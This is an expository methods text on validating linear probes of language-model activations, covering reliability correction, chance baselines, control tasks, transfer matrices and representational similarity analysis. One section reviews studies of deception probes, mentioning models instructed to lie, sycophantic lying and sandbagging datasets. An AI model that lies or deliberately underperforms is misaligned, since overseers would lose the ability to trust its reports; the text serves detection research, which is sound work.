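Noise in two directions usually makes them look less alike than they are. Let the estimates be *a* + *e* and *b* + *f*, where *a* and *b* are the noise-free directions and the errors *e* and *f* are independent with mean zero. The expected dot product is still *a·b*, but the errors make both estimates longer. Their expected squared lengths are |*a*|²/*R*ₐ and |*b*|²/*R*_b, where *R*ₐ and *R*_b are the two reliabilities. Dividing the dot product by the lengths gives

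observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(*R*ₐ × *R*_b)

If the reliabilities of the city and element directions are 0.64 and 0.81, the square root of their product is 0.72. An observed cosine of 0.40 then implies a true cosine of 0.40 / 0.72, or about 0.56. Noise explains part of the gap between 0.40 and 1, but the two directions still differ.

This formula requires the reliabilities of the full samples. Using the uncorrected split-half cosines, which would be 0.47 and 0.68 here, would wrongly raise the answer to 0.71. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) omits the Spearman–Brown step in a similar analysis of attention heads, and therefore calls its adjusted correlations a diagnostic rather than an estimate. It also classes an effect as unresolvable when the effect's split-half correlation is below 0.3. A small correlation between such an effect and something else is not evidence that the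 two are unrelated. Corrected values become very uncertain at such low reliabilities and can exceed 1, so the raw cosine and both reliabilities should be reported with them.

When reliabilities are high, the correction can rule out noise as the reason for a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant context changes eight models' accuracy on each question, and found almost no correlation between models. On one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, each model's reliability was at least 0.75, so noise could have reduced any true correlation by at most a quarter.

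The assumption most likely to fail is that the errors are independent. If two directions are computed by subtracting the average of the same neutral items, they share the error in that average. When the neutral group and the two groups it is subtracted from are equally large and equally noisy, this shared error alone gives two directions that contain only noise a cosine of about 0.5.

Shared items also matter when researchers compare two versions of a model on the same prompts. Varshney compared refusal directions before and after quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the cosine with the original direction was 0.965, while the average split-half cosine within the 4-bit model was 0.980. The difference was more than twice the spread across splits, so the direction had moved despite the high cosine. At 8 bits, the cosine was 0.9999. Varshney reports only that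 the test detected no movement, because it could have missed a small one.

Correcting only one side is sometimes appropriate. In *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026), the Spearman–Brown correction raises the split-half reliability of the brain data from 0.578 to 0.732, and correcting for that reliability raises the correlation between an image model and the brain data from 0.390 to 0.456. The image model needs no correction because it always gives the same output for the same image. This holds only for claims about those images, since the choice of images adds error on both sides when the claim is about images in general.

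### Comparing results with what chance would produce

A cosine or an AUROC also needs a *null*, the value the same procedure gives when the structure is absent. For two random directions in *D* dimensions, the cosine has a standard deviation of about 1/√*D*. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) counts a cosine as above baseline if it exceeds 2/√*D*, which is 0.04 in 2,048 dimensions. That baseline is too low for raw activations, which often share a large common component. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), activations for unrelated questions had an average cosine above 0.90 in several Qwen models. Subtracting one class average from another removes the shared component.

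*SteerCheck* (2026) also uses stricter random directions. One kind lies within the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most. Another comes from the study's own matched pairs after randomly reversing the sign of each difference, which keeps the items and the method but breaks their link with the label. However, the signs rarely balance exactly, so some of the original direction remains. If the signal is strong, the supposedly random direction can still align closely with the real one.

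Shuffling the labels, the last step of the surface-feature check, also gives an estimate of the AUROC expected by chance when the best layer is picked. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, probes trained on shuffled labels had a mean AUROC of 0.488 across all layers. Picking the best layer raised the average to between 0.54 and 0.58, depending on the register, and the highest value was 0.622. Probes trained on the real labels scored 0.71 to 0.77, which is still clearly better than chance, but by a smaller margin than a comparison with 0.5 suggests.

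Choosing the layer on separate data avoids most of this inflation. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) divides its words into three groups and picks the layer for each test group using the other two. The best of the 12 layers on the test group was only 0.001 to 0.019 more accurate than the layer picked this way. The inflation tends to be larger with small test sets, where layers differ more by chance.

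*Control tasks* test whether the probe itself could have learned the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed them for studies of grammar. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) sets out the recipe:

1. Give each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective.
2. Relabel the whole text accordingly and train the same kind of probe on it.
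3. Subtract the control accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*.

A flexible probe can memorise arbitrary labels, so it has low selectivity. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

Critics dispute what control accuracy measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve a control task for every word that appeared in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so it depends on the model's representations as well as the probe. Control tasks also need something that recurs, such as a word. The cities recur in the truth design, so the researcher could give each one an arbitrary label, train the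 probe on two formats and test it on the third. A high score would show that the probe can recognise individual cities.

A model with random weights is a useful null because its activations still reflect the words in the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared probes on BERT, an early language model, with probes on copies of BERT with randomly reset weights. For parts of speech, only the probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better, in the statistical sense, than those on the random copies.

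### A spectral test of stability

The checks so far re-estimate the direction. Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, instead proposes a condition under which a probe ought to be stable. It uses the matrix Γ, the average of *hh*ᵀ over activations *h*. The eigenvectors of Γ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the mean squared activation along its eigenvector. The probe uses only the *k* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The *eigengap* is the difference between eigenvalue *k* and eigenvalue *k* + 1. If Δ is the size of the error in estimating Γ from a sample, then

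sin θ ≤ Δ / eigengap

where θ is the largest angle between the estimated and the true *k*-dimensional subspace. Huang's rule is that the probe is stable when Δ is smaller than the eigengap. The number of items needed grows with log *D* and with one over the squared eigengap, so halving the eigengap roughly quadruples it.

Huang tested the rule only on synthetic data with known Γ, using bell-shaped and heavier-tailed distributions and 100 to 1,000 samples. The angles stayed within the bound. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a probe that fails it may still be stable. With real activations, Γ is unknown, so the researcher has to estimate it as well as Δ, which can be estimated, for example, from the difference between two halves of the data.

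A more serious limitation is that Γ contains no labels. In Set A of the toy example, Γ has rows (2, 2) and (2, 5), eigenvalues 6 and 1, and leading eigenvector (1, 2). The eigengap of 5 makes this eigenvector easy to estimate, but the eigenvector weights continent twice as heavily as truth and has an AUROC of only 0.75. Huang's criterion can therefore show that a researcher would recover the same subspace again, but not that the subspace contains the property of interest.

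### Testing the method on constructed representations

The direct way to check a whole procedure is to build activations with a known structure and see whether the procedure recovers it. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues did this in *Everyone Was Right* (2026) for a study of words that belong to two grammatical classes. They tested whether a model's representation of "walk" as a verb contains anything beyond what the model represents for "walk" in general and for verbs in general. They call this remainder the *interaction*.

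The remainder also includes any sampling noise, so a naive estimate would show an interaction everywhere. Houghton and colleagues split each word's occurrences into two halves, estimated the interaction in each, and took the dot product of the two estimates. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average. The researchers then constructed vectors with a chosen interaction and ran the same analysis on them, 252,000 times in all. The table shows results for 24 occurrences of each word in each class and at least 768 dimensions.

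| Interaction's share as constructed | Median share measured | Middle 95 per cent of runs | Runs reporting an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 5% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09–0.11 | 100% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19–0.30 | 100% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49–0.59 | 100% |

The medians are accurate and the false-alarm rate is the intended 5 per cent, although some runs give estimates that are far too high. Raising the variance between contexts to 50 times the variance between words and classes hardly changed the medians.

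Houghton and colleagues also trained small neural networks on an artificial language without any interaction. The method indicated an interaction in 45 per cent of the runs that used a nonlinear activation function. Because its false-alarm rate on constructed vectors was about 5 per cent, they concluded that the networks had created the interaction. Knowing that the language had no interaction could not have settled this alone, because a network may not preserve the structure of its training data.

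For the truth design, the researcher could construct two directions with a cosine of 0.5, add noise resampled from real activations, and check whether the corrected cosine is near 0.5. Real noise is much larger in some dimensions than in others, so evenly spread artificial noise would make the test too easy.

### Six moral directions from 32 pairs each

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used many of these checks to study moral concepts. Moral Foundations Theory, from social psychology, divides moral judgement into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It treats the first three as protecting individuals and the last three as binding people into groups. Reblitz-Richardson asked whether a model has one general moral direction, six unrelated ones, or six distinct directions with something in common.

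For each foundation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated pairs of one moral and one neutral sentence, matched for length, syntax and topic. Reblitz-Richardson used 32 pairs per foundation for training and 8 for testing. The main model, OLMo-2 1B, has 16 layers and 2,048 dimensions, so each probe fitted 2,049 parameters to 64 sentences. Accuracy was nearly perfect in most layers, but a perfect score on 16 test sentences is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 0.79.

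To measure stability, Reblitz-Richardson retrained each probe on 200 bootstrap samples. The average cosine between the retrained and full-sample directions ranged from 0.74 to 0.85, and from layer 6 onwards all but one of these averages exceeded the study's threshold of 0.8. For differences of means with 32 pairs, a bootstrap cosine of 0.80 corresponds to a reliability of only about 0.42, and 0.85 to about 0.60. With a maximum-margin probe, pure noise could produce a cosine of 0.80. The study's probes may not behave exactly like either, so these figures are rough guides, but they show that the threshold is too lenient. Comparing probes trained on separate halves of 16 pairs each would have been more informative.

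The directions do contain signal. On longer narrative texts, they scored the moral version above the neutral one in more than 95 per cent of pairs for every foundation.

At layer 7, the mean cosine between the six directions was 0.26, and all the pairwise cosines were positive. The true values are probably higher, because each foundation has its own neutral sentences, so the errors should be roughly independent and would pull the cosines towards zero. The same procedure gave a mean of 0.06 on the model before training.

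Reblitz-Richardson also built six non-moral directions in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their mean cosine was 0.013, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two sets was 0.20 to 0.24. When six non-moral concepts shared one pool of neutral sentences, the mean cosine rose to 0.53, which illustrates how much shared items can raise it.

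These results support the claim that, in this model, the six moral directions are distinct and share a component that the six non-moral directions lack, but they don't establish that the component is moral. It could reflect emotion, since moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged and, as Reblitz-Richardson notes, the study lacks a comparison with emotional but non-moral pairs. It could also reflect a shared domain, since the moral foundations all belong to one and the non-moral concepts are largely unrelated. Six kinds of weather or six sports would be a fairer comparison. A larger OLMo-2 model and a related model with a different architecture gave similar cosines, but all three models come from one developer and were trained on comparable text.

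The study found no sign of the theory's two groups, but its test had too few foundations to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The test compares the average cosine within the groups with the average between them, then repeats this for every way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten such divisions, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.10. The observed *p*-values in OLMo-2 1B were 0.40 to 0.80. Eight concepts in two groups of four would allow 35 divisions and a smallest *p*-value of 0.03. Reblitz-Richardson also did not test the method on constructed directions with known groups, and describes the result as a lack of evidence for grouping rather than evidence against it.

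The study instead reports that care pairs with sanctity, because a clustering algorithm grouped them together at 10 of 16 layers. The cosine similarities provide little support for this pairing. At layer 7, care was closer to fairness (0.26) and loyalty (0.25) than to sanctity (0.23), and the closest pair was loyalty and authority (0.33).

A further experiment used 300 moral dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of each dilemma's direction lay in the plane of its two foundations. At the best layer for each pair, the average share was 0.118, against 0.044 for planes of unrelated foundations. Averaging over all layers gave 0.091 and 0.039, so the effect does not depend on picking the best layer. The study accepted a bootstrap cosine of 0.7 as stable here, but with 16 training pairs per direction, a difference of means computed from pure noise would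 have a bootstrap cosine of about 0.72.

Reblitz-Richardson re-estimated the foundation directions in the larger OLMo-2 model from 30 published vignettes, five per foundation. The mean cosine between these directions was 0.42 to 0.62, depending on the layer. Reblitz-Richardson attributes these high values to the small sample. The shared neutral baseline used for these directions is a more likely cause, because independent noise lowers cosines. Directions for the same foundation from the two item sets had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 at layer 12, while different foundations within the original set averaged 0.41 by the same method at layer 8. A direction estimated from five vignettes is very noisy, so attenuation explains part of this gap, but we can't tell how much without split-half reliabilities for both sets.

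## Applying a probe to item sets it was not built on

The way to find out whether a probe built on one item set works on another is to test it there, because a low cosine between the two sets' directions doesn't show whether it will, even after correction for noise.

### Reading a transfer matrix

With several item sets, researchers arrange the results in a *transfer matrix*, with a row for each set used to train a probe and a column for each set used to test it. In the diagonal cells, the probe is trained and tested on different items from the same set, and each family of items is kept entirely in either the training or the test portion. An off-diagonal cell should be compared with the diagonal cell in its column, because both probes are tested on the same items. The diagonal cell in its row uses different test items, which may be easier.

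The matrix below comes from an invented model that extends the earlier toy example. In every set, the first coordinate averages 2 higher for true statements than for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 4 higher for European cities than for Asian ones, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each continent. As before, truth and continent are unrelated in Set A, and the true statements in Set B are the European ones. In Set C, the true statements are the Asian ones. Each probe is a difference of means computed from unlimited items, so there is no sampling noise.

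| Trained on / tested on | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Set B | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Set C | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

The probe from Set A scores 0.92 on Set B, while Set B's own probe scores 0.99. The latter scores higher because it also uses the continent, so the gap does not indicate a flaw in the transferred probe. A diagonal cell, which gives a probe's score on the set it was built on, can therefore be too high a standard for transferred probes.

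In the other direction, from B to A, the AUROC is only 0.61. The angle between the two directions can't explain this asymmetry, since their cosine is 0.45 whichever comes first. For bell-shaped classes with equal spread,

AUROC = Φ(*w·δ* / √(2 *w·Cw*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *δ* is the difference between the class averages in the test set, and *C* is the covariance within its classes. Both *δ* and *C* change with the test set. Set B's direction, (2, 4), weights continent twice as heavily as truth. On Set B this gives Φ(20 / √80), or 0.99, but on Set A the continent only adds noise.

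The probe built on Set B has an AUROC of 0.09 on Set C because the link between continent and label reverses between the two sets. The six off-diagonal cells average 0.54, which looks like no transfer and hides both the reversal and the success of Set A's probe.

The 0.92 and 0.61 alone would not rule out other explanations. Set B might have too few items, which would make its direction noisy, and more training items would help. Or the classes in Set A might be so close together that a slight error in the direction causes more misclassifications there than on Set B. Checking this would require knowing how far apart the classes are in each set.

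### Finding out why transfer failed

Four checks, in this order, narrow down the cause of a failed transfer:

1. *Refit the whole probe on the new set* and test it on held-out items there. If this fails too, the property may not be linearly readable from those activations, or the set may be too small. Try several layers, since the best one may differ between sets. If refitting succeeds, compare the new probe with a text-only classifier in case the new set has surface cues of its own.
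2. *Refit only the threshold.* Keep the direction and choose a new cut-off using some labelled items from the new set. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so this check matters when the failure is in accuracy or another measure that does. If accuracy recovers, the probe still orders the items correctly and the scores have merely shifted, which factor models treat as a difference in intercepts.
3. *Compare the directions after correcting for noise.* A corrected cosine near 1 suggests that more training items would help. A lower one means that the directions really differ, though the cause may still be a nuisance.
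4. *Train on the pooled sets and test on a set left out.* Pooling Sets B and C cancels the continent and gives the direction (2, 0), which scores 0.92 on Set A without having used any of its items.

For the third check, a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test items predicts transfer better than an ordinary cosine. This weighted cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores introduced in the previous section. Across pairs of truth and honesty datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, Ying and colleagues found that the weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variance in transfer AUROC, against 56 per cent for the ordinary one. It also captures asymmetry in transfer, because its value depends on which set supplies the test items. In the invented model, the weighted cosine between the directions from A and B is 0.72 on Set B's items and 0.27 on Set A's.

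The close fit is partly expected. Each dataset's own probe ordered its items almost perfectly, so any other probe whose scores correlated strongly with that probe's had to do well on those items too. The weighted cosine shows which differences between directions matter for transfer, but not whether those differences come from the model or from the training items.

### Truth across tasks, prompts and subjects

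In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that truth directions found with simple factual statements also worked for other topics and sentence structures. This was early evidence for a general truth direction. Poulis and colleagues point out that Marks and Tegmark looked at particular layers, used only factual statements and gave the model no instructions.

Poulis and colleagues wrote nine tasks of 1,000 to 2,000 items each. Three tasks used plain, negated and paired statements about cities. Another three required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", with lists of two, five or six cities. The last three used equations with one, two or three operations.

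At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe trained on plain statements transferred well to negated and paired ones. It also transferred to counting over two cities, which the model can solve by checking two facts, but it did much worse on longer lists. Training on the two-city lists didn't help, as that probe scored 0.57 on five-city lists, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. The higher score shows that the information is in the activations, so the two-city probe must be using the wrong direction for longer lists. But longer lists also make longer statements, so the cause could be length as well as counting.

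On hard arithmetic, however, even the refit probe, trained on three-operation equations, scored only 0.59 on held-out equations of the same kind with the wrapper "Is the following correct?". With so little readable signal, poor transfer to that task isn't evidence of a different truth direction.

The wrapper also changed which tasks appeared to share a direction. Without instructions, the probe trained on two-operation equations transferred only weakly to the three simple factual tasks. When the model was told to evaluate each statement, the same kind of probe averaged 0.96 on those tasks. A researcher who used only bare statements would have concluded that arithmetic and factual truth have less in common.

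Poulis and colleagues also traced the reversed scores on negated statements in early layers to a direction that separates true from false in opposite ways for plain and negated statements. At layer 7, this direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance, compared with about 10 per cent for a direction that works for both types of statement. The two were about equal by layer 12, and the direction that works for both dominated in later layers. An earlier study, which examined only layer 12, described truth as a two-dimensional subspace. Poulis and colleagues consider this subspace a passing stage in the computation.

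In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested how well probes transfer from one topic to another. Their three datasets cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Each includes statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so no model could have learned whether these statements are true. In 16 models, they compared ordinary true–false probes with a three-valued probe, which uses all the tokens of a statement to classify it as true, false or neither.

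Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added conformal prediction to the true–false probes so that statements could also be classified as "neither". This calibration step gives each statement a set of plausible labels, and they counted a statement as "neither" unless its set contained exactly one of "true" and "false". The true–false probes did moderately well on their own dataset but transferred poorly, and they often classified statements about invented things as true or false with high confidence. The three-valued probe did better on both tests.

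This comparison disadvantages the true–false probes because they were not trained on "neither" statements. Their low scores could reflect a failure to separate true from false statements, a failure to identify the third class, or both. Computing AUROC on the true and false statements alone would distinguish these failures. A three-class linear classifier that used only the last token is a fairer comparison. It performed about as well as the three-valued probe within a dataset but transferred less well. This suggests that the three-valued probe benefits from searching all the tokens or from the calibration step, which the classifier lacked.

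### Grammaticality and language proficiency

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, built a 40 × 40 transfer matrix for each of 25 models. Each item set contains pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". The sets belong to broader phenomena, such as agreement. Li and Kim trained each difference-of-means probe on 1,600 sentences, using activations from the word where the error becomes clear or from the final punctuation mark.

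A cell counted as a success if the probe was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels, by at least 5 percentage points on average. At the punctuation mark, 94 per cent of cells succeeded in Llama-3.1-8B and 8 per cent in the smallest model, Pythia-14M. Leaving out cells whose training and test items came from the same phenomenon lowered the success rate by only 2.2 points on average. But accuracy was 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, and this gap was 14.0 points at the word where the error appears. The probes therefore seem to contain both a general component and one that depends on the kind of error.

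Some of this pattern comes from the wording. Probes transferred better between sets that shared more words or had similar sentence lengths, but accuracy stayed well above the shuffled-label level after Li and Kim adjusted for these similarities. They also trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which reverses the usual link between grammar and probability. Average accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 points in any model. A probe that relied mainly on probability would have lost far more accuracy, as Set B's probe did on Set C.

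How well the probes transferred from English to other languages depended on the model. The Llama models lost few successes, while OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B lost many. Accuracy was modest throughout. Even in the five models with the strongest signal, the English probes averaged 66.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) report a much less favourable result for language proficiency. They used 6,049 essays by language learners from nine corpora in seven languages, graded on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. Their probes predicted the grade from the activations of seven embedding models, which are language models trained to represent a whole text as one vector. They tested the probes on a random fifth of the essays, then retrained them with one whole corpus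 left out each time. The second test is the pooled check from the end of the list above.

The table gives the average quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the human grades and penalises large errors more heavily. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The text-only classifier used just essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

| Predictor | Random held-out essays | Held-out corpus |
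|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Text-only classifier | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Margin | 0.141 | 0.043 |

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned features of the corpora, such as topic and language, instead of a general proficiency scale. The shrinking margin supports this, but the text-only classifier also fell by 0.110, about half as much as the probes, so part of the probes' loss may come from changes that would hurt any predictor.

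Five of the nine corpora were the only ones in their language, so leaving one out also left out its language. Grades came from expert raters in some corpora, crowd-sourced comparisons in one, and the level of the student's course in another. In the Italian corpus, 775 of 806 essays had one of two adjacent grades, which left little variation to predict. Kappa also depends on cut-offs, and the probes used cut-offs learned from other corpora. Refitting the cut-offs on each held-out corpus would show whether the probes still ranked the essays correctly.

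The difference between the two studies may come more from their items than from the properties themselves. The 40 grammar sets share a language, a sentence-pair format and a labelling rule, and pairing removes most differences in topic. The proficiency corpora differ in all of these. Li and Kim also judge success by whether there is any reliable transfer, whereas Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan measure how much performance drops. An average kappa of 0.379 on unseen corpora would probably count as partial success by Li and Kim's standard. The grammar probes also show a drop of the kind Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan measure, since they lose accuracy when the phenomenon changes.

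### Deception

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested four sizes of Gemma 3 on three datasets of 2,000 examples each. In the first, the model answers factual questions honestly or falsely, as instructed. The second uses role-play that requires a character to deceive. The third comes from the MASK benchmark, in which the model's stated answer contradicts its estimated belief. These are the AUROCs for the 4-billion-parameter model.

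| Trained on / tested on | Factual questions | Role-play | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.215 |
| Role-play | 0.874 | 0.982 | 0.854 |
| MASK | 0.327 | 0.488 | 1.000 |

The role-play row resembles Set A's, with good transfer to both other datasets. The MASK probe is perfect on its own items and at chance on role-play, so the asymmetry is even larger than in the invented example. The values 0.215 and 0.327 suggest that some feature correlates with the label in opposite directions in the factual and MASK items. None of these patterns was stable across model sizes. Transfer from role-play to MASK fell from 0.854 to 0.222 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

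Kumar interprets the failures as evidence that different kinds of deception occupy separate regions of activation space. But each example was labelled according to the instruction the model received, and the model didn't always comply, so between 29 and 41 per cent of the supposed lies in the factual dataset may have been correct answers. The probe detected these examples as reliably as the real lies, which suggests it was detecting the instruction to lie. The matrix may therefore show how well probes transfer between kinds of instruction.

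Another problem is the choice of layer. Kumar refitted the probes at the layer that worked best for each test set, found no improvement on average, and concluded that mismatched layers did not explain the poor transfer. But the averages reported before refitting for the two largest models, 0.711 and 0.602, don't match the off-diagonal averages in the transfer matrices, 0.575 and 0.418.

A further experiment suggests that layers matter a great deal. When the largest model answered in styles such as Shakespearean or sarcastic, a probe trained on plain answers scored 0.49 on average over four styles. In a second experiment, which used a different layer, the probe scored 0.92 without extra styles in its training data and 0.98 with four other styles added. Kumar credits the extra variety for the rise from 0.49 to 0.98, but most of it seems to have come from something else, probably the change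 of layer.

A probe can transfer perfectly between item sets because it detects a confound they share. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested them on lies about others, such as history and science. It reports an AUROC of 1.000 for all six transfers in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but notes that the probes may have learned the template common to all the lies. Transfer between these sets cannot reveal whether they did, because the template has the same relationship to the label in every set. Training on one format of deception and testing on another could reveal it.

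### Several representations or one poor estimate

Researchers disagree about what a failed transfer implies. Some, including Kumar, conclude that the model has several separate representations. Ying and colleagues object that a shared direction may exist even though no probe built on a single item set finds it. Sets B and C show this is possible, since the model has a single truth coordinate and yet each set's probe reverses the other's order.

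Their main evidence is that a probe trained on all their datasets together succeeds, but they tested it on new items of kinds it had already seen. Suppose a model stored four kinds of truth along four perpendicular coordinates. A probe trained on the first three kinds could learn the weights (1, 1, 1, 0) and work on all three, because in each kind one coordinate carries the signal and the others add only noise. It would perform at chance on the fourth kind. Success on the training kinds is therefore compatible with both a single shared representation of truth and a separate one for each kind.

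Ying and colleagues suggest, similarly, that the general directions may combine several specific ones, which would explain a steering result. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding specific directions to the model's computation usually raised its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while adding the general direction lowered it.

They also looked for specific directions by removing the general ones from the activations and training new probes on what remained. Each new probe worked on the kind of truth it was trained on and was near chance on the others. This shows that specific directions exist in the activations, but not that they represent kinds of truth. A language model wrote most of the statements, and a cue found in only one dataset would produce the same result.

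Comparing versions of a model gives better evidence that the model contributes to the failure. Probes trained on four ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the version trained as a chat assistant. If the items had been the only cause, the scores should have been similar. But the models generated the sycophantic answers themselves, so the items may have differed between versions.

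There is evidence that better estimation can recover much of the lost transfer for deception probes. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) restricted a probe to a small subset of the principal components of its training activations, the directions along which those activations vary most. The probe then transferred nearly as well as one trained on the test distribution. Discarding components can't add information, so the original probe must have had access to a direction that transferred but given too much weight to other features.

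Choosing the right components is harder. Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the texts at the extremes of each component and judge whether the contrast looked like a general form of deception. On a dataset about insider trading, keeping the highest-scoring components closed 78 per cent of the gap to a probe trained on the test distribution, but it closed only 25 per cent on a dataset about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

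More varied training sets can also help. According to Ying and colleagues, Junteng Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that truth probes trained on one dataset lost about 25 per cent accuracy on others, whereas probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well. The variety of the datasets matters more than their number, because an added dataset can cancel a nuisance variable only if that variable relates to the label differently there.

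If a probe trained on several pooled item sets works on a new kind of item, that is good evidence for a shared direction, provided the new items don't share a template or some other cue with the training sets. Failure is weaker evidence for separate representations, because the training sets may all have had the same flaw. The case for separation is stronger if each set's own probe beats a text-only classifier, the directions still differ after correction for noise, and pooled probes stay near chance on new kinds of items even as the training sets become more varied. The results so far for counting and sycophantic lying don't meet that standard, so it is still unclear whether either has its own truth direction.

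## Comparing geometry between item sets

Two item sets can yield unrelated directions for the same concepts, even when those concepts are arranged the same way within each set. Suppose a model's directions computed from stories are (1, 0, 0, 0) for joy, (−1, 0, 0, 0) for fear and (0, 1, 0, 0) for surprise, while those computed from photographs of faces are (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), in the same order. Every story direction has a cosine of 0 with every face direction, so a probe built on stories would be useless on faces. But within each set, joy is opposite fear, and surprise is at right angles to both. A claim about representational geometry concerns this arrangement, so it can be true even when a probe built on one set fails on the other.

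The same reasoning allows comparisons between models. A cosine between directions from two models usually means little, because their coordinates don't correspond and may differ in number. Distances among concepts within each model can still be compared if both measurements cover the same concepts and use the same kind of distance.

### Representational similarity analysis

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008 to compare brain recordings with one another and with computer models. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps: computing a distance for every pair of concepts, correlating the distances from one source with those from another, and testing the result statistically.

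The distances form a *dissimilarity matrix*. For *n* concepts, it has *n* rows and *n* columns, with zeros on the diagonal. It has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate values because the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. A common distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. RSA usually compares two matrices by Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the distances. Here are invented distances among four concepts, with ranks in brackets.

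| Pair | Stories | Faces | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.2 (1) | 0.3 (2) | −1 |
| ac | 0.7 (4) | 0.6 (3) | 1 |
| ad | 0.8 (5) | 0.9 (6) | −1 |
| bc | 0.6 (3) | 0.8 (5) | −2 |
| bd | 0.9 (6) | 0.7 (4) | 2 |
| cd | 0.3 (2) | 0.2 (1) | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 12. With six pairs, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × 12 / (6 × 35), or 0.66.

To see whether chance could produce this value, the researcher relabels the concepts in one set in every possible order and recomputes the correlation each time. Four concepts have only 24 orders, so the *p*-value can't fall below 1/24, or about 0.04. Here, five of the 24 orders, including the original, give a correlation of at least 0.66, so *p* is 0.21. Swapping a and b in the face data would raise the correlation to 0.89. Six concepts have 720 orders and 15 distances, which makes a convincing result possible.

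Noise makes estimated distances too large, because two concepts with identical true averages will still be some distance apart in a sample. Schütt and colleagues allow for cross-validated estimates, which can be negative and average zero when the true distance is zero. One such estimate applies the split-half dot product, which Houghton and colleagues used for grammatical classes, to the difference between two concepts. Without cross-validation, a concept with few items can look more distant from the others than it is. Noise also lowers the correlation between matrices, just as it lowers the cosine between directions.

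### Linear CKA and Procrustes alignment

Linear *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares dot products instead of ranked distances. Let *V* and *W* be matrices from two item sets, with one row per concept, after subtracting the average row from each. Then

CKA = ‖*W*ᵀ*V*‖² / (‖*V*ᵀ*V*‖ × ‖*W*ᵀ*W*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the cosine between the two tables of dot products among concepts. Widely separated concepts dominate it, whereas every pair has equal influence on RSA's ranks.

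CKA can be high for unrelated sets when there are few concepts. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so two random sets of equal-length vectors have almost the same table of dot products and a CKA close to 1. More generally, the average CKA over all relabelings of *n* concepts is

1 / ((*n* − 1) × √Σ*p*² × √Σ*q*²)

where *p* and *q* are the shares of variance that each set's principal components explain. The average RSA over all relabelings is zero, which makes RSA easier to interpret.

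*Orthogonal Procrustes alignment* compares the vectors themselves after rotating one set, *V*, to fit the other, *W*. It finds the rotation or reflection *R* that minimises ‖*VR* − *W*‖. If the singular value decomposition of *V*ᵀ*W* is *U*Σ*Z*ᵀ, the solution is *R* = *UZ*ᵀ. The score is the average cosine between each rotated vector and its counterpart. Factor analysts use the same kind of rotation before comparing factors across groups.

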